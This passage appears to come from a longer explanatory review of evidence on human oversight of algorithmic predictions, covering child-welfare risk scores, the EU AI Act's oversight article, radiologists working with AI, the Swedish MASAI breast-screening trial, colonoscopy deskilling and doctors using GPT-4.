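One of the tool's two models estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance of another report. Each gives every child a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score in the family. If a child's placement score is at least 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation. The worker can still dismiss it, but only with a supervisor's approval.

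De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the launch of the risk score. Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but chose them differently. Among families who met the conditions for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The county later discovered that the tool had been showing some wrong scores, partly because its database queries had returned zeros for facts that were on file. The researchers recalculated the scores and looked at what workers had done with the faulty ones:

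| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated families who should have had a mandatory label about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. They were worse at resisting scores that were too high, and clearly resisted them only in the highest range.

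Automation bias would have led the caseworkers to miss the families whose risk the tool had understated. They may have avoided this mistake without noticing any error in the score. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the risk themselves. Many had also done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether new staff would do as well.

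A recalculated score can also be wrong about a family. But among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. This is good evidence that the workers had found families who needed help, although the same records could have influenced the investigators.

Judges in Maryland were more selective about which errors they resisted. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing recommendations that were too high or too low because of human error. Judges tended to discount those that were too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

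### Did the workers reduce racial disparities?

Findings about race in Allegheny County seem to conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues found slightly fewer investigations of Black children and slightly more of white children after the tool's launch, but no significant change in the disparity. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues calculated that following the tool alone would have led to an investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points, and the researchers credited the workers with the difference. County officials objected that the comparison was hypothetical, because the tool had never made decisions alone.

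Other researchers, including Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024), credit the tool with reducing disparities. Both findings can be true, because workers with the tool may treat families more equally than workers without it, and more equally than they would by following its scores alone. Neither comparison shows which disparities are justified, since an investigation can protect a child in danger or distress a family that has done nothing wrong.

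### A field experiment in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Their trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers met to discuss new reports, and they investigated about 30% of them. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20.

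The score estimated the chance that the authorities would put a child into foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model relied mainly on the family's history with child protection. It left out race and ethnicity, and only the workers had information about the new allegation. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

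Grimon and Mills measured harm by linking the children to hospital records across the state. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into one index, and counted visits from 30 days after the child entered the trial:

| Visits | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
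| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The combined index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. All six outcomes changed in the same direction, but none of the changes was statistically significant by itself at the 0.05 level. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the way they combined them, and one of the alternative combinations they tried gave a p-value of 0.10. They also detected no effect on later reports or on removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even large effects on removals. The results are encouraging evidence of less harm, but another trial could well find a smaller effect.

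The workers achieved this without following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the scores. A high score often meant that an investigator had visited recently, so another visit might add little. State law could also require workers to investigate a serious allegation against a family with no history, or rule out an investigation when the allegation didn't amount to abuse or neglect.

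Workers chose better among families with similar scores. When they had the scoring tool, the children they decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits for harm. Among the children they did investigate, the share in whom investigators found an injury rose from 6% to 11%. Workers' meeting notes more often mentioned custody, other children in the family and changes over time. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. This fits their finding that the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases.

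Legal constraints prevented a test of the algorithm alone, so the researchers estimated how it would have done by investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured the algorithm. For example, they assumed that when workers investigated a child the algorithm would have passed over, the child would have been no worse off without the visit. Workers with the tool still did slightly better than this estimate, unless investigations help children by an implausibly large amount. The difference was not statistically clear, so the abstract's claim that the combination "would outperform" automation is too confident. But the result gives no reason to expect that full automation would have protected children better.

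It also gives little support to a rule like Allegheny's that makes investigation mandatory for high scores. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom workers had not investigated later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With the tool, the difference was 0.1 standard deviations, so workers had already found most of the children whom a mandatory rule could have helped.

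The evidence on race is weaker because the trial included only 170 Black children. Without the tool, workers investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. With the tool, the gap nearly disappeared, but the smallest group in this comparison had only 23 children. If the algorithm alone had decided, Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated significantly more often than they were by workers without the tool, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

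### What the law expects of a human overseer

Courts and lawmakers have usually required human control over risk scores without asking for evidence that it helps. Wisconsin's Supreme Court did so in 2016 in the case of Eric Loomis. The judge who sentenced him to prison had mentioned his high-risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool. The court ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The score must also come with written warnings, including that it describes groups rather than individuals and that the company keeps its method secret.

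A judge can satisfy this ruling without knowing when the score is wrong. The low-skill judges in the mid-Atlantic city presumably had reasons for their overrides too. General warnings may not help much either, since the students in Skitka's experiment followed about as many wrong prompts even when told to check every prompt.

The European Union's AI Act goes into more detail. It classes many systems used in policing, courts and public services as high-risk, and Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

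- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system.

Organisations that use a high-risk AI system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

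Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that most research shows people cannot provide the oversight that policies demand. In his view, requiring it anyway gives the public a false sense of security and makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. It also lets the agency and the company that sold the tool escape blame, because they can say that a human made the final decision. Green wants agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to show evidence that their form of oversight works.

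His first criticism is right about most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but too sweeping when applied to the child-protection workers, who had information that the tools lacked. His remedy is sensible in both cases. The Colorado trial is the sort of evidence he asks for, and a county that ran a similar trial could find out whether its own staff were more like those workers or the judges.

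An experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives some support to his doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. But the applicants were invented, and the participants had no interview or phone call that could give them information the AI lacked.

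Another reason to keep a human in charge is that the person affected can challenge the decision. European data-protection law already gives people the right to contest many fully automated decisions and to have a human step in. Someone who contests a score may know facts that can justify an override. For example, the court may have the wrong criminal record on file, or the person may have missed a hearing because they were in the hospital.

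People have little reason to contest a mistake in their favour, so appeals will correct more unnecessary detentions than mistaken releases. Appeals are least useful in child protection, where the worst mistake may be to leave a child without help. In the Colorado county, when workers dismissed a report about a family, the family often never learned of it.

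## What happened when doctors worked with diagnostic predictions?

In a large experiment, radiologists were no more accurate on average when they could see an AI's predictions, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. But in a Swedish trial of breast screening that used an AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan, the radiologists found more cancers with much less reading. Other studies have found that an AI's mistakes can mislead doctors, and that doctors may do worse without an AI after working with one.

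### Radiologists with an AI, the patient's history, or both

A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray could be pus, blood or some other fluid. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, and without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. Radiologists can usually read about a cough in the patient's notes, but many AI systems are given only the image. This extra information should give radiologists a good chance of improving on the AI's predictions.

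In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists read them with no other information, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. Before they began, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

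Most lung conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each condition and counted it as present if their average estimate was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with this panel. The main results held when the researchers defined the standard in other ways, such as by leaving out patients the panel was unsure about.

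The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. AUC is also the measure used to test Epic's sepsis model. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate would reach 0.88.

On average, the radiologists got none of this benefit. When they could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and those predictions shrank by 18%, but their estimates came no closer to the experts' verdicts. They also took about 4% longer over each patient. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, though this small gain may be partly because the experts had seen the history too.

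The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, but neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a follow-up by Daniel Martin, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which found that radiologists gained more if they had a realistic idea of their own accuracy.

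### How useful information made radiologists less accurate

Extra information can't make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, because she can always ignore it. If radiologists do worse with the AI's predictions, they must be using them badly. To measure these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what each radiologist thought without the AI's prediction. In part of the experiment, radiologists judged the same patients both with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the cases in between.

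The researchers used a machine-learning model to estimate the best prediction anyone could make from the radiologist's first estimate and the AI's. They then compared it with what she had actually reported after seeing the AI. They described her behaviour with this formula:

new log-odds = d × her own log-odds + b × the AI's evidence

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). An ideal reasoner would have b and d equal to 1 and would count as evidence only what the AI adds to her own knowledge. In the best-fitting version, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.

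By itself, this would only make the AI less helpful than it could be, because a radiologist who adjusts partway in the right direction still improves. The harm came from a second mistake, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 60% chance, and the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is three times the usual rate, it looks like further evidence that the patient has the condition. But the radiologist has already counted the cloudy patch that raised the AI's figure. The fact that the AI found the same image less worrying than she did is probably a reason to lower her estimate. With the values above, the formula instead raises it:

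0.88 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.26 × [log(0.3/0.7) − log(0.1/0.9)] = 0.71, or a probability of 67%

When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, but the best use of the information would have lowered them.

The researchers sorted the cases by how the AI's evidence looked on its own and how much it really added to the radiologist's estimate. Error here is the gap between her probability and the panel's verdict, which counts as 0 or 1, so a negative change is an improvement:

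| The AI's evidence | Share of cases | Actual change in error | Change with the best use of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed the right way and looked no stronger than it was | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Pointed the right way but looked stronger than it was | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Seemed to point the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The gains in the first group and the losses in the other two nearly cancel out. The last column comes from a statistical model that assumes a radiologist's reported probabilities reflect what she saw in the image, so it is less certain than the measured changes.

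This problem differs from ordinary algorithm aversion. A hospital that persuaded its radiologists to give the AI more weight would correct the first mistake but could worsen the second.

### Giving each case to a radiologist or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without its predictions. Showing them the predictions didn't save time either.

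The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of missing a condition. The researchers assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, most of them without the AI. The most accurate division would produce fewer errors than having radiologists read everything alone, and would save about $4.90 per patient.

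The recommendation depends on how radiologists use the AI now. If they combined its predictions with their own knowledge perfectly, they should see the predictions in many more cases. Training might therefore change the recommendation, but the experiment gave participants little chance to learn from outcomes.

Nobody in the experiment worked under the recommended system. The researchers calculated its results from how radiologists had performed on a mixture of easy and hard cases. A radiologist who knows that the AI has handled the easy ones may become more suspicious of the rest. The calculation also covers only one condition at a time, but a real X-ray may show several.

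Participants also knew that they were reading old cases for a study. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines radiologists who used an AI to help find blood clots in the lungs of current patients. Their agreement with the AI changed over time and differed consistently between radiologists. The study interprets this as a sign that they were using their judgement instead of automatically accepting or rejecting the AI's output.

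### Sorting scans in Swedish breast screening

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. Only about five in every thousand women screened turn out to have cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could identify which mammograms most needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, gave each scan in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

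Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the trial's results on detection and workload. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add the results after two years of follow-up. These include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due:

| | Two radiologists | With AI support |
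|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | – | 44% lower |

Screening with the AI found 29% more cancers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The result for interval cancers is less certain: there were 82 with the AI and 93 without it, but the true rate with the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but may not be true elsewhere.

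Screening with the AI found an extra 1.4 cancers per thousand women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per thousand, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, but some might never have caused problems, and treating those would harm the women. The higher share of cancers found by screening doesn't show whether early detection helped, because it includes harmless cancers too. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

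### Why sorting differs from checking every prediction

A radiologist who checks every prediction can improve on the AI only if she recognises its mistakes. If the AI's score is instead used to decide how many people read each scan, it can be useful even if nobody can tell when it is wrong, as long as most cancers end up in the group with two readers.

If 100 of 1,000 scans get the highest score, radiologists make 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. One radiologist still reads each low-scoring scan, so the AI never clears a woman by itself. This system is safer than the division of labor that Agarwal and colleagues propose, in which no radiologist would see some of the X-rays, but it saves less work.

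When researchers ran the version of the AI used in MASAI on past mammograms, it gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. In a system like MASAI's, a single radiologist would have to find the other 13%. A newer version gave the highest score to 93.5%. Neither version gave the highest score to more than about 45% of the cancers that had appeared between screenings, so better sorting may not reduce the number of those cancers by much.

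MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting, because the radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks. Perhaps the marks helped them find cancers they would have missed, and sorting saved time. A trial that used the scores only for sorting could separate the two effects.

Another way to avoid influencing radiologists is to hide the AI's result until they have given their own assessments. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's score. If the score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, but two radiologists still had to read every scan.

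Some systems work without a doctor. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI examined 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, and no specialist checked its results. It detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on who would otherwise have examined the patients, and how soon.

### When the AI is wrong about a mammogram

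Radiologists who see an AI's opinion while reading a scan may repeat its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists with different levels of experience rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, after seeing a rating they believed an AI had suggested. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggested rating was wrong.

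Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers didn't compare these results with radiologists' performance without AI. Good suggestions may have raised accuracy above its normal level. If so, the gap in accuracy between good and bad suggestions overstates the harm from the bad ones. The experiment is good evidence that suggestions influence radiologists, but it can't show whether the radiologists would have been more accurate without them.

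A later experiment tracked readers' eyes to see what happens when an AI misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in these cases, the share of cancers a typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers were also less likely to look at the cancer, and spent less time on it when they did. They seem to have searched less carefully because the AI had marked nothing, much as students in Skitka's flying task stopped checking their gauges.

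A drop this large would be serious, but its effect on screening depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 cancers, and readers would find 71% of the other ten without it but only 39% with it. With the AI, they would miss about three more of those ten. If its marks helped them find four more of the 90 it marked, they would still find more cancers overall. Experiments with many AI mistakes can show how people react to them, but a trial such as MASAI is better evidence of the overall effect.

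### Colonoscopy after doctors had worked with an AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and doctors who find them in more of their patients prevent more cancers. Several AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, with 685 patients, such a system raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

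But a doctor who gets used to these marks may search less well without them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations by the same 19 doctors in the three months before and the three months after its introduction:

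| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The share for examinations without the AI fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

After the AI's introduction, doctors found more adenomas with it on than off, but they did no better with it than they had before it arrived. If working with an AI makes doctors worse without it, trials in which doctors alternate between working with and without the AI may exaggerate its benefits, because part of the measured gain would come from their worse performance without it.

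However, the comparison was not randomised, and other things changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the number of adenomas, and included more men, which would tend to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the patients.

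Doctors may also have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Rushing or a change in patients would lower the detection rate on every day after the AI's arrival, including days when it was on. The figures in the table are consistent with this, but also with a loss of skill.

There are other reasons for caution. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after, so the study gives no sign that doctors missed more of these.

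Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on an AI could make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Doctors who were only paying less attention could recover quickly after a reminder, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill. The researchers call for randomised trials, which could also follow doctors for longer than three months to see whether their detection rates recover.

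### Doctors with language models

A language model can suggest diagnoses from a written description of a patient, a more open-ended task than marking a growth on a screen. Sánchez searched four medical databases up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of doctors using a language model for this kind of reasoning. He excluded preprints and chose the studies alone, so he may have missed others.

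The trial tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Doctors who could use it scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for doctors who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access therefore had much better answers available but made little use of them. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also didn't benefit from a system that was better than most of them.

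The trial is better evidence of how doctors and GPT-4 interpret the same facts than of which would do better in a clinic, so the 92% doesn't show that GPT-4 was a better doctor. Somebody had already questioned and examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, which is often the hardest part of a diagnosis. The doctors also lacked the private information they could have gotten by talking to a patient.

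OpenAI and other companies have since released much stronger models. Doctors can gain more from these models, but only if they know when to follow a model's answer. Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors trained in how AI works still followed a model's wrong advice, though he considers the evidence for such harms limited.
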